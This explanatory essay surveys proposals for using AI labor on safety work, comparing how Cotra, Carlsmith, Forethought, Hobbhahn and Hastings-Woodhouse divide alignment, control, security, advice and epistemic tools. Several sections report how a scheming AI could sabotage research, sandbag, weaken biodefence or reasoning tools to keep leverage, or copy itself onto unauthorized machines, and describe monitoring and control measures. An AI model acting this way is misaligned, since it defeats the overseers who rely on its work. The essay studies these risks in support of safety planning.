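# Strategic advice and epistemics among the uses of AI labor for AI safety

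## What AI labor is and how it could be used for safety

AI labor is work that AI systems do and that people would otherwise have to do, such as writing software, running experiments or drafting a policy. The amount available depends on compute, meaning the processing power of computer chips, and on the range of tasks the systems do well. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, and some people in the field now propose using large amounts of AI labor for that purpose. Some of the jobs they list are technical, like finding security holes in software before attackers do. Others involve advice and public reasoning, like helping a head of government decide whether to negotiate, or helping a society work out what is true. Compute used for one job is not available for another at the same time, so anyone who takes these proposals seriously has to ask how much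 of the labor each job should get, and whether advice and better reasoning compete with the technical work or support it.

### Why the supply could grow suddenly

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while the "AI population" grows about 25-fold a year. It measures this population as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution. The compute available for running AI models grows roughly 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, which together give the 25-fold figure.

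Growth at that rate adds little to the total amount of research for a long while, because AI systems start out doing so little of it, and then the total jumps. Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as all human researchers together. A year later they do 25% as much, and a year after that about six times as much.

The 25-fold figure assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue until AI matches human research effort, which is far from certain. If they do continue, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the figure is probably too low, because it counts extra copies of a system but not improvements in each copy's abilities. They also expect mathematics and computer science to advance fastest, while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments.

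AI research is one of the fields that AI labor can speed up. Better systems can do more of the work of building their successors, which can then do that work better still. Many writers call the burst of progress that would result an intelligence explosion. It has not happened, though parts of the loop are visible. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic also wrote that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that such a system is not inevitable.

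### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls the period when AI does most AI research but humans can still control it "crunch time". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said this period might by default last only about 12 months before systems appear that could easily take over the world. She proposes that once society has good evidence that crunch time has begun, it should redirect as much AI labor as it can from further AI research to protecting people from the next generations of AI.

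Cotra presents redirecting AI labor as similar to a pause but more flexible. Nearly 100% of AI labor goes into making better AI and more chips on the default path, and 0% would under a complete stop. Her proposal allows any share in between, and it also gives people a way to use a pause if they get one. She would much rather see the transition take 10 or 20 years than one year. But a company that redirected its AI labor on its own would fall behind its rivals, so she hopes that a clear alarm would make coordination possible.

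Cotra thinks people should use AI now for any protective task it can help with, rather than wait for crunch time. Crunch time differs from today in that time is short and AI labor is plentiful, including labor that can make AI systems better at tasks their developers have neglected.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes much the same strategy as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, AI labor makes AI more capable. In the other, people use safe AI labor to improve three "security factors": the ability to develop new capabilities safely, the ability to judge how risky a development is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Improving these factors gives people safe access to more capable AI labor, which they can use to improve the factors further. The hope is that the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capability loop. Some people reject the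 strategy's basic premise. Carlsmith reads the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, as holding that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people, probably with enhanced minds, have made radical progress by themselves.

Even for its supporters, one condition of the proposal is that crunch time lasts long enough for people to notice it and use it. Cotra has in mind at least six months or a year, without any drastic slowdown. If a system crossed some threshold and became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything, and probably nobody would notice before it was too late. Carlsmith describes a related "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but cannot overpower humanity given the precautions in place. He is not sure it exists. AI systems might gain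 both abilities at once, or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot before they get much out of it.

The other condition is that the systems are good at more than AI research. In the extreme case Cotra imagines, they are brilliant at tasks such as making their successors learn from fewer examples, and useless for everything else. People would then know that crunch time had begun but be unable to put the labor to use. She takes quite seriously a milder version, in which systems do worse the further a task is from machine-learning research and software engineering. Developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks where success shows quickly, such as writing code that runs, and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the companies work harder on coding and AI research than on anything else. Much technical safety research closely resembles machine-learning research,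 so it should benefit early, but negotiation, policy design, moral philosophy and tools for better reasoning may not. As a partial remedy, Cotra suggests using some of the abundant AI research labor to fill those gaps. This might work, but it would take up part of an already short window.

### Misalignment and scheming

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A more specific and more worrying possibility is scheming, in which the system seeks power to achieve such goals and hides this from the people in charge of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes two ways scheming could spoil AI labor. A system might sabotage the research it produces, or it might deliberately hold back good work it could do, which researchers call sandbagging. AI labor can also go wrong without scheming, because people cannot tell good research from bad.

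Cotra argues that misalignment could compromise any use of AI labor. She was disagreeing with Wiblin, who had suggested roughly that it matters mostly when people ask AI systems to help align AI systems. A misaligned system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have reason to do poor work on biodefence. It would also have reason to undermine tools that make people more thoughtful, since thoughtful people might realise that it was misaligned. Cotra is still fairly optimistic that, with precautions, people can get useful work out of early systems, as long as they are not yet vastly superhuman.

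### Six uses

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI systems already help with parts of it. For example, a researcher can have a model read the transcripts of an experiment and flag those in which another model only pretended to share its developers' aims. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical work like this, which people can check against results, from conceptual work, which they can check mostly by thinking more about it.

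Control covers measures meant to keep the use of an AI system safe even if the system is misaligned. These measures do not depend on knowing the system's goals. A typical job for AI labor is to review another system's work and pass anything suspicious to a person. Authors differ on where control ends and alignment research begins, and *AI for AI safety* counts this kind of oversight and monitoring as alignment research.

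In cybersecurity, AI labor would protect computer systems against intruders, both people and AI systems acting on their own. Cotra's example is having AI find and patch vulnerabilities in a power grid before someone else's AI exploits them. Better security worldwide would also make it harder for a rogue AI system to copy itself onto machines it isn't authorized to use.

Governance support is the use of AI to help design policy, negotiate, verify agreements and carry out the daily work of regulators. One task is to develop an inspection method that would let one country confirm that another is keeping to a limit on AI training without learning the other's commercial or military secrets. AI could also help officials draft effective export controls.

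Strategic advice is AI help for a particular decision-maker in choosing what to do, such as whether to train, deploy, pause or negotiate. For example, the head of an AI company may have a new model ready and a competitor a few weeks behind. An AI adviser might set out what is likely to happen if the company releases the model now or waits, and which missing piece of information would help most in deciding.

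Collective epistemics is how well a group or society finds out what is true and shares that knowledge. AI labor can help with this through widely used tools, such as one that warns readers when another AI system is trying to manipulate them.

Three of the uses are technical (alignment research, control and cybersecurity) and two are epistemic (strategic advice and tools for collective epistemics). The sixth, governance support, falls between the two groups. People have proposed other uses too. Cotra and Carlsmith, for example, would both put AI labor into defence against biological weapons.

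### Why advice and epistemics get merged

Strategic advice goes to particular decision-makers, while collective epistemics is a property of a group, and a society can be poor at it even when its leaders have excellent advisers. Cotra's point about transparency shows the difference. If AI companies reported signs of an intelligence explosion only to a small government office, the officials might understand the danger and still fail to get anyone to act, because costly action needs a society-wide conversation in which outside experts, including known sceptics, examine the evidence and give their views in public. Better advice to the officials would not create that conversation. Equally, even with a well-informed public, a chief executive would still need advice on what to do with a model that is ready to release.

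Many lists group strategic advice with epistemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse put tools for epistemics, deal-making and decision advice under the single aim of improving collective decision-making. Cotra would "lump" coordination, compromise, negotiation and truth-seeking into one cluster, at least from today's vantage point. Her example is the division of resources in space, where rival powers would need to see which bargains are possible and agree on one. A practical reason for grouping them is that the same piece of work can serve either purpose. For example, a minister could use a private forecast of a rival government's response as advice, and publishing that forecast would add to collective epistemics by letting everyone read it and argue about it.

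The merger obscures a choice about whom to help. A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety* observed that it treats wisdom as a diffuse quality of a whole civilisation, and that making specific actors wiser would be more targeted. A drawback of targeting is that the advice first benefits whoever receives it, whatever they want it for.

### From a minimal system to Superalignment

The plan to automate safety work began with alignment research alone. Carlsmith credits Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, with proposing a "minimum viable product" for alignment in 2022. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, which could then help to align stronger systems. Leike saw that such a system might be close to one that speeds up AI progress even more. In August of that year, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) stated that the company's goal was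 to build an AI system that helps solve all other alignment problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue this goal under Leike and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year deadline and a promise of 20% of the compute the company had secured to date. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. It lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said that it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never came near its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.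 One of them said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share, which could have meant either 20% or 5% in each of the four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Cotra finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still expect, in their stated safety plans, that AI systems will do more and more of the safety work.

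## The published lists of uses and how they divide the work

OpenAI's Superalignment team had one use for AI labor, alignment research. The lists published since early 2025 are longer, but they are hard to compare because they were written to answer different questions. For example, Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, asked which AI tools people should build early, while Cotra discussed what to do with plentiful AI labor during crunch time. Different questions suggest different ways of dividing the work, so the place of strategic advice tends to vary from list to list.

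### Sorting by step

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives a detailed list of technical and epistemic uses of AI for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It sorts the most promising applications into three groups, epistemic, coordination-enabling and risk-targeted. These follow the steps of dealing with a danger, which are seeing it and working out which strategies might help, agreeing on a strategy, and carrying it out.

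Forethought gives three examples of epistemic applications. The first is forecasting, especially of new technologies and their strategic consequences. The second is AI for collective epistemics, such as systems that check facts or rate other AI systems for truthfulness. The third is AI for philosophy, which might help people avoid a disastrous moral error that is hard to notice.

The coordination-enabling examples are tools for negotiation, for verifying or enforcing treaties, and for "structured transparency". With structured transparency, an AI monitor might confirm that nobody is building a weapon while keeping people's other activities private. Forethought warns that coordination tools could also help a small clique take and keep power. It adds that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to issue credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before people are wise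 enough to choose well.

The risk-targeted applications are automated safety research, information security, and monitoring for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Safety research here includes theoretical alignment, control, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), so all three share one of the nine entries. Forethought nonetheless thinks that automating safety research early enough could decide whether people lose control of the world to AI.

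Some of the nine entries help with more than one step. Information security is in the risk-targeted group, but Forethought recommends it partly because it would slow the spread of powerful models, which would make it easier for developers to coordinate and agree not to race. A forecasting system with a strong record could help rival governments see what is coming, and might also help them reach an agreement by bringing their expectations into line.

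The leading example of an epistemic application in Forethought's summary is strategic advice, from AI assistants that prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations. But Forethought's detailed examples include no such assistant. The closest is forecasting, which provides only part of what a leader needs in order to choose. Advice comes up again when Forethought suggests collecting examples of past errors, which developers could use to build systems that help people avoid big mistakes.

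It matters that this is a list of applications to speed up. Forethought describes four ways to do that:

- gathering training data and designing ways to grade performance
- building scaffolding, which is software around a model that helps it do a particular task
- persuading companies and governments to spend compute on the application
- removing obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust

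Only the item about compute directly concerns the division of AI labor. A very important application may still need little help if companies will build it anyway. Forethought thinks help might speed up applications with obvious commercial value by a few weeks or months, and some others by many months or even years. It also advises people choosing what to work on, suggesting that perhaps 30% of those working on existential risk should make such applications a focus now.

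The piece comes closer to addressing how to divide AI labor when it describes strategies that would become practical only if thinking took very few resources. Forethought lists these under four headings, with AI safety and biosecurity now separate. AI systems could update a whole database of knowledge with each new piece of information and flag where it might change a strategy. They could search a large range of possible agreements and examine what different coalitions would think of each. In biosecurity, they could give each person individual advice about exposure to a disease. In AI safety, they could assess the effects of many possible changes to a model's internal settings on its alignment, and choose among them.

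Forethought accepts that other applications might help. Better crops, for example, could reduce hunger, which could make war less likely and so lower existential risk. But it guesses that the highest priorities will still fall within its three groups. One reader tried to sort some earlier notes into these groups and found several ideas that didn't fit neatly into any of them. Investigative journalism that uses AI to search public sources is epistemic work, but its purpose may be to help people act together. The same is true of projects that monitor AI companies or score legislators on their records. The reader classed research on AI welfare as a risk-targeted application, while admitting that Forethought didn't really have it in mind. These difficulties would be a problem for anyone who wanted to give each group a budget, but they don't seem like a serious objection to using the three steps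 to ask what a society is missing.

### Sorting by danger

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026, Wiblin asked Cotra which specific problems she wanted AI labor to solve. She named four areas: alignment, cyberdefence and biodefence (which she called broad societal defences), and, more speculatively, the use of AI to improve collective decisions.

Cotra's biodefence example runs from detecting a new pathogen to developing medical countermeasures and manufacturing protective equipment. AI labor could help with the research, and robots might speed up the manufacturing if they are good enough by then. But some of the work is probably not for AI at all. Stockpiles of masks and vaccines take a long time to build, so she thinks people may do better to specialise in such things now and leave to AI what it will do well. A list sorted by danger naturally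 includes work for people, because each danger needs a defence whether people or AI provide it.

Improving collective decisions is different from the other three. Cotra describes a general ability that would help with many dangers, though she says one could think of it as a kind of psychological defence. People would become better at finding the truth together and at finding compromises. AI tools might search a vast number of possible policies for one that many people like and can trust.

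This part of her list grew during the conversation. Wiblin read out some of what Forethought calls "grand challenges", problems that advanced AI may create for society:

- society might commit itself too early to particular values
- the people who operate AI systems might use them to seize power
- rival powers might fight over resources in space
- AI might disrupt people's ability to find out what is true
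- competition among many AI systems might create harsh new pressures

Cotra agreed that the threats on this list were real problems, and put many of them under a single function, her cluster of coordination and truth-seeking.

There is a good argument for doing this, because nobody knows which of these problems will turn out to be serious, as Wiblin pointed out, and a general ability to reason and bargain would be useful for any of them. But the problems differ in structure. Rival powers in space might all prefer some deal to a destructive race. A group that expects to succeed in seizing power has no such reason to look for a deal, and other people would need to notice and stop it. Cotra said "a lot" of the challenges and did not go through them one by one, so she may well have had exceptions in mind.

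She does not list advice to a particular decision-maker as one of her four areas. It presumably falls under better decisions, although she describes these as collective. She divides the work more finely when discussing what AI systems may be bad at, but does not single out advice there. Control is not one of the four areas either. She discusses it mainly as a way to get useful work from systems people do not fully trust, but also counts control research among the most important things for early systems to help with.

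### Sorting by research area

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, uses a definition of safety work that he calls broad. It includes monitoring, control, alignment research, computer security "and more". Hobbhahn belongs to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and he divides the work much as a technical researcher would. His areas include:

- evals, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do
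- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses
- monitoring, in which one system watches another for bad behaviour
- interpretability
- scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it
- the science of deep learning

For computer security, he only refers readers to a post by another author.

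Within each area, he also distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI systems carry out a procedure that people have designed, from research automation, in which they take over more and more of the research itself, including the ideas. Evals are an example of how pipeline automation could develop. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that models could write many short test questions. Hobbhahn's next step is to have them build complex environments in which to test a model. After that, agents would work day and night to improve perhaps a million such scenarios, while people supplied the threat models, meaning accounts of how an AI system might cause harm. In the last step, the AI systems would do the threat modelling too.

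He describes stages of research automation, from help with basic tasks, through well-defined projects of 30 minutes and then four hours, to months of work with almost no human decisions. When he wrote the post, he thought people could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research. Monitoring could gain a lot from both kinds of automation, because many small variations are worth trying, but the science of deep learning aims at new insights, so it has few fixed procedures to automate.

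This division shows that "alignment research" covers several uses, which become available at different times. Hobbhahn expects AI to take over much of the technical work on evals or monitoring before it can help meaningfully with threat modelling. Threat modelling is the item on his list closest to strategic judgement, since it requires people to think about events that have not happened and that they would rather not test.

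Hobbhahn leaves out governance on purpose. He writes that the period ahead requires both governance work and technical preparation, but his post covers only the technical side and he would like others to think about the rest. His silence about strategic advice is therefore not evidence that he thinks it is unimportant. One person who replied to the post raised a different gap, warning that people who automate empirical alignment research without its theoretical and philosophical foundations might start AI systems improving themselves with no framework that would still work for a superintelligence. This person treats philosophy as part of alignment work, whereas Forethought lists it under epistemics.

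### Sorting by institution

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would follow if the US government took direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether the government should do so. One of her seven safety features is a plan for using automated researchers. The project's safety teams would write the plan and a board would approve it. The plan would limit the AI systems' authority and how much they could speed up development, and it would list safety agendas and experiments for them to work on.

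Hastings-Woodhouse asks for this list but does not write it. She mentions OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment strategy as an example of what it might include. Elsewhere she recommends a separate team for each safety agenda, because nobody knows which will work. She would limit acceleration so that people can keep up with the results. If AI made development 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review.

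Other offices in her plan would do some of the work of strategic advice. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each major checkpoint, and could use the project's own AI models to forecast if the board agreed. A separate division would collect intelligence on rival countries and prepare plans for several crises, including a US pause, a threat of war, the theft of a model and a coup by people inside the project. Another team, probably in a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify international agreements. Of these three bodies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests AI help only for the risk monitoring team.

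Hastings-Woodhouse separates the offices because the people who decide how to handle a risk make value judgements and come under political pressure, and either could distort their estimate of how large the risk is. She cites a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council called for a clear distinction between estimating risks and deciding how to handle them. The council did not recommend separate staff, because separation might make communication harder, but she thinks the stakes of AGI justify going further. She would also keep the intelligence division apart from the teams that build AGI, so that nobody has a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster.

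Hastings-Woodhouse's plan conflicts with the idea of a single AI adviser. An adviser to a chief executive would normally both predict what will happen and help the executive decide what to do about it, but her plan separates these two jobs. She is writing about human staff, though the same concern might apply to AI systems if one system's forecasts came to favour the course it had already recommended.

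### Sorting by function

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sorts the work by his three security factors: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, given at Anthropic in April 2025, describes a simple model of how these fit together. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI system it has built. Its "safety range" is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay below the top of the safety range all the way to superintelligence.

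Safety progress extends the safety range, and capability restraint holds back the frontier. Risk evaluation tracks where the range and the frontier are and predicts where a given plan would put them, using methods such as tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

The factor a piece of work belongs under depends on what the work achieves, so the same work can fall under different factors. Alignment research normally contributes to safety progress. But Carlsmith also considers the possibility that neither people nor AI researchers of top human ability can solve the alignment problem. Automated alignment research would still be useful in that case, because it could produce evidence of the danger and help persuade people to respond. It would then contribute to risk evaluation and, through that, to capability restraint.

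Capability restraint is something people do, not really a job for AI labor in the way that writing an eval is. Carlsmith distinguishes several forms of it. A company with a lead over its rivals can use that lead for safety work, or a company can drop out of the race. Governments can regulate companies in their own countries, and can also make agreements with each other, which he considers the hardest case. AI labor can contribute by helping people negotiate or verify such agreements.

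The three factors don't include a separate one for epistemics. In his talk, Carlsmith says AI could help with alignment research, risk evaluation, "our coordination and epistemology" and governance mechanisms. He groups epistemology with coordination, much as Cotra's cluster does. He also counts overall safety strategies as part of conceptual alignment research, so some strategic work falls under what other authors would regard as a technical use.

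His example of a race between two countries shows how one piece of advice can serve two factors. Suppose that if your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the global order. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and the rival shapes the order if humanity survives. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two in value. You have a strong argument for rushing if you expect the rival to rush, but if you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

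How bad that is depends on how much you value each outcome. Say extinction is worth 0 and an order shaped by your own country is worth 1. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order. Holding back is better if the shared order is worth more than about 0.56.

An AI adviser that estimated these probabilities, or judged what the rival was likely to do, would be doing risk evaluation. If the leader held back as a result, the advice would also contribute to capability restraint. Collective epistemics can contribute to restraint too. Carlsmith points out that a country that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless of what it expects others to do. Anything that corrected this belief would help with restraint, even if its designers intended it only as a tool for finding the truth.

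### The lists side by side

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* provides another list, for a later stage when people let AI systems do nearly all safety work and make the strategic choices. The table includes it with the others.

| List | Principle of division | Uses named | Where strategic advice falls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Steps in handling a danger | Forecasting, collective epistemics, philosophy; negotiation, treaty verification, structured transparency; safety research, information security, pandemic monitoring | Among epistemic applications, without an entry of its own | The daily work of regulators |
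| Cotra, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Mostly the danger to defend against | Alignment, cyberdefence, biodefence, better collective decisions | Presumably under better collective decisions | A separate place for advice to one decision-maker |
| Hobbhahn | Research area, and how much of the research AI takes over | Evals, red-teaming, monitoring, interpretability, scalable oversight, model organisms, science of deep learning, computer security | Nowhere; threat modelling comes closest | Governance (left out on purpose) and public reasoning |
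| Hastings-Woodhouse | The office responsible | Safety research by automated researchers, risk forecasts | Split between risk monitoring, scenario planning and the board | The safety agendas themselves; AI help with crisis planning |
| Carlsmith | The function served | Safety progress, risk evaluation, capability restraint | Across risk evaluation and restraint, and partly inside alignment research | A separate factor for epistemics |
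| Redwood Research | What AI systems must do once people defer to them | Advancing alignment and lagging abilities, handling outside risks, buying time, making strategic choices | The AI systems make the choices themselves | Public reasoning as an aim of its own; its breakdown counts as an outside risk |

### The same work under different headings

Treaty verification is categorized less consistently across the lists than almost any other use. Forethought classes it as a coordination tool. Hastings-Woodhouse assigns it to a team outside the core AGI project, partly because the technology is less sensitive than the models and other countries could help develop it. It would support capability restraint in Carlsmith's scheme and fit best under buying time in Redwood's. It is outside the scope of Hobbhahn's post, although much of the work is engineering.

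Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to classify, because they could count as either technical or epistemic uses. Hobbhahn treats them as a field of technical safety research, while Carlsmith counts them as risk evaluation, along with forecasts. The reader who tried out Forethought's categories argued that benchmarks and similar tests should count as epistemic tools, whereas Forethought discusses benchmarks mainly as a way to speed up other applications. A company that uses many AI agents to test its own models is already using a good deal of AI labor for epistemics by the reader's classification, but possibly none by Hobbhahn's.

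The lists differ mainly in how finely each author divides the work, so it is a mistake to compare them by counting entries. Alignment is one of four areas for Cotra and part of one entry in nine for Forethought, while Hobbhahn spreads it over most of his list. None of these authors says what share of AI labor each use should receive.

The choice of categories would start to matter if somebody tried to set such a share. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that governments might require companies to use most of their compute for something other than making AI more capable. She replied that a law requiring half of it to go to safety would first have to define safety research, and that regulators would need far more technical expertise than they have now to enforce it. Forecasting tools for ministers would probably count towards that half under Forethought's idea of what reduces risk, but probably not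 under Hobbhahn's definition, even though it is broad.

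## What strategic advice and epistemic tools would do

Anyone drafting a law on compute for safety would need to know what AI systems would do to give strategic advice or improve collective epistemics. Forethought's 2025 list gives little detail on this, but a later Forethought series gives more, describing tools that near-term AI could make possible. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which introduces the series, warns that the tools people actually build may look quite different. One group of tools is for strategic awareness, which means understanding what is going on and what might happen next, and another is for collective epistemics. A third group includes an automated briefing, which would prepare the relevant facts for someone facing a decision. This is the closest the series comes to an AI adviser, though a good adviser would presumably use the other tools as well.

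### Forecasting on request

People tend to ask about the future in terms too vague to test. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) for strategic awareness describes a tool that would turn a vague question into several precise ones, perhaps with the user's help. If a user asked how good UK AI will be in two years, one of the precise questions might be whether a British company will have a model in the top ten on a named benchmark by a certain date. A model trained for forecasting would look up similar past cases for each question, search for other information (possibly including the user's private data) and produce a probability. The user would then get a summary and an explanation of how the precise questions might differ from what they wanted to know.

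Forecasts can be checked against what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. An average over hundreds of questions measures forecasting skill far better than a single score does, and developers can train systems to lower that average.

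Working tools for forecasting on request already exist. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research a question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found, and each gives a probability with its reasoning. The results vary a lot from run to run, because an agent may miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate. A simple average of the forecasts helps a great deal. Asking another model to read all the forecasts and choose a number did worse than the average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent that looked for disagreements and ran more searches to resolve them worked better.

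The last step corrects for hedging. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, perhaps 60% when the true probability is 85%, so the system pushes them towards 0% or 100%. One way is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%.

FutureSearch sells forecasts through a programming interface and an add-on for AI assistants, and offers a guide to forecasting the outcomes of a decision. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which includes a trial of this product, says using it is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

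Developers often test these systems on past questions, which works only if the system can't look up the answer. The method in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) removes search results that contain later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* still rates live tournaments as more reliable, because later information often leaks into tests on past questions. However, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a single fake news article can change a live forecast.

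### Scenario planning

A forecast gives the probability of an event, but someone choosing between two actions also wants to know how each might play out. In Forethought's sketch of scenario planning, the user describes a situation and an action they might take. The system fills in the details and asks the user to settle the important ones or leave them open as variables. It then identifies the main actors and simulates events in steps. AI systems play the actors, as people would in a wargame, while another system acts as "game master" and judges what their decisions lead to.

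The tool would run the scenario hundreds of times and look for patterns. The user would get estimates of how likely the main outcomes are, a list of the points where small changes made a big difference, and a way to ask what would happen under a different plan.

Scenarios are much harder to check than forecasts. Nobody can tell until 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative. Developers could run the tool on historical situations or compare its near-term results with expert forecasts, but Forethought accepts that no such test can fully distinguish an accurate scenario from a merely coherent one. Running the scenario many times averages out random variation, but if the game master makes governments back down too often, that error will affect every run. The share of runs that end in war is therefore not a probability of war in the sense that a forecaster's estimate is.

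Researchers have built parts of this tool. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a language model chooses one economic, one security and one diplomatic action for each of five governments in each of two rounds. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis simulation, or rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. The full planning platform is still a proposal. Forethought thinks a basic version would be easy to build and might be useful anyway, since people have always used scenarios more to broaden their thinking than to predict.

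### Automated analysis of public sources

Intelligence analysts and investigative journalists use public records to work out what an organisation is doing and why. They call this open-source intelligence, or OSINT. It takes a lot of time, so journalists don't use it for most news stories.

Forethought's automated version would take a news story or public statement and compare it with a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved. It would then return about a page of points on their likely incentives and on what the news suggests about things they have not disclosed. If an AI company announced that it was delaying a model for safety reasons, the tool might give the evidence for three explanations: a real safety problem, a shortage of chips, and a weak product.

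Knowing which of these explanations is right is harder than generating them, and sometimes impossible from public information. The best check is to turn each explanation into a prediction. For instance, a company that is short of chips will probably try to buy more. Forethought would begin in areas where the truth usually comes out, such as how companies behave around their earnings reports. It also expects organisations to respond to such tools by choosing more carefully what to reveal. Language models are already reasonably good at combining public material, but Forethought presents the tool as something to build, perhaps starting with a newsletter or a browser extension.

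### Tools for a whole society

The tools above could serve a single leader. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) for collective epistemics describes tools meant to change what is easy to believe or get away with across a whole society.

Reliability tracking would show how well a public figure's past statements have held up. The system would sort specific claims from those statements into facts, predictions and promises. It would check facts against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did. Each type of claim would get its own rating, so a chief executive could be rated accurate about products but unreliable about dates. People could game the ratings by making only dull claims or deleting bad ones, so Forethought would also track who says interesting things and who deletes claims. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought estimates that assessing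 one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to its source. The system would split a document into separate claims, follow the citations for each, and rate the sources, checking for ones that only cite each other. Ten articles that repeat one press release would count as one source. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but the complete system is a proposal and might not be very useful until it covers a great many documents. Errors would also build up along a chain of citations. If the system gets each link right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all of a ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

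The tool for adding context to misleading claims is the most developed of these, because it is already in use on the social network X. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes too.

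Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these AI writers, which they run at SpaceXAI, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, has two models draft up to three notes each, filters out the weak ones, and later deletes notes that are getting poor ratings. Because the volunteers' time is limited, X lets writers with a higher hit rate submit more notes. The hit rate is the number of a writer's notes rated helpful, minus the number rated unhelpful, as a share of all its notes. A writer may submit 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, and 500 at 20%. By the operator's own figures, this writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed as helpful in June 2026. An outside field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), found that the AI notes it tested earned helpful status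 less often than human ones, although they were at a disadvantage in timing.

Forethought would extend community notes to the whole internet and use AI to predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. This would be faster, but the human check would come after publication instead of before. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues that human raters should remain the only judges, because trust in the system depends on their judgement rather than on who wrote the note.

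Forethought's honesty tests apply to AI systems themselves. In a "flip test", the tester gives a model the same argument twice, changing only which company or ideology it belongs to, and checks whether the verdict changes. A similar test changes the user's apparent opinion to see whether the model tells people what they want to hear. In a third test, a program lists every claim a careful reader could take from an answer, checks each against sources, and penalizes statements that could mislead. Forethought proposes publishing the results as regular rankings, starting with a single test.

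A flip test works without anyone knowing the right answer, because the verdict should be the same either way. This makes it useful for strategic questions, where the right answer may never become clear. But it detects only the bias it was designed to detect, so a test that swaps only who made a proposal would not catch a model that always favoured faster AI development.

### Whether to resume a training run

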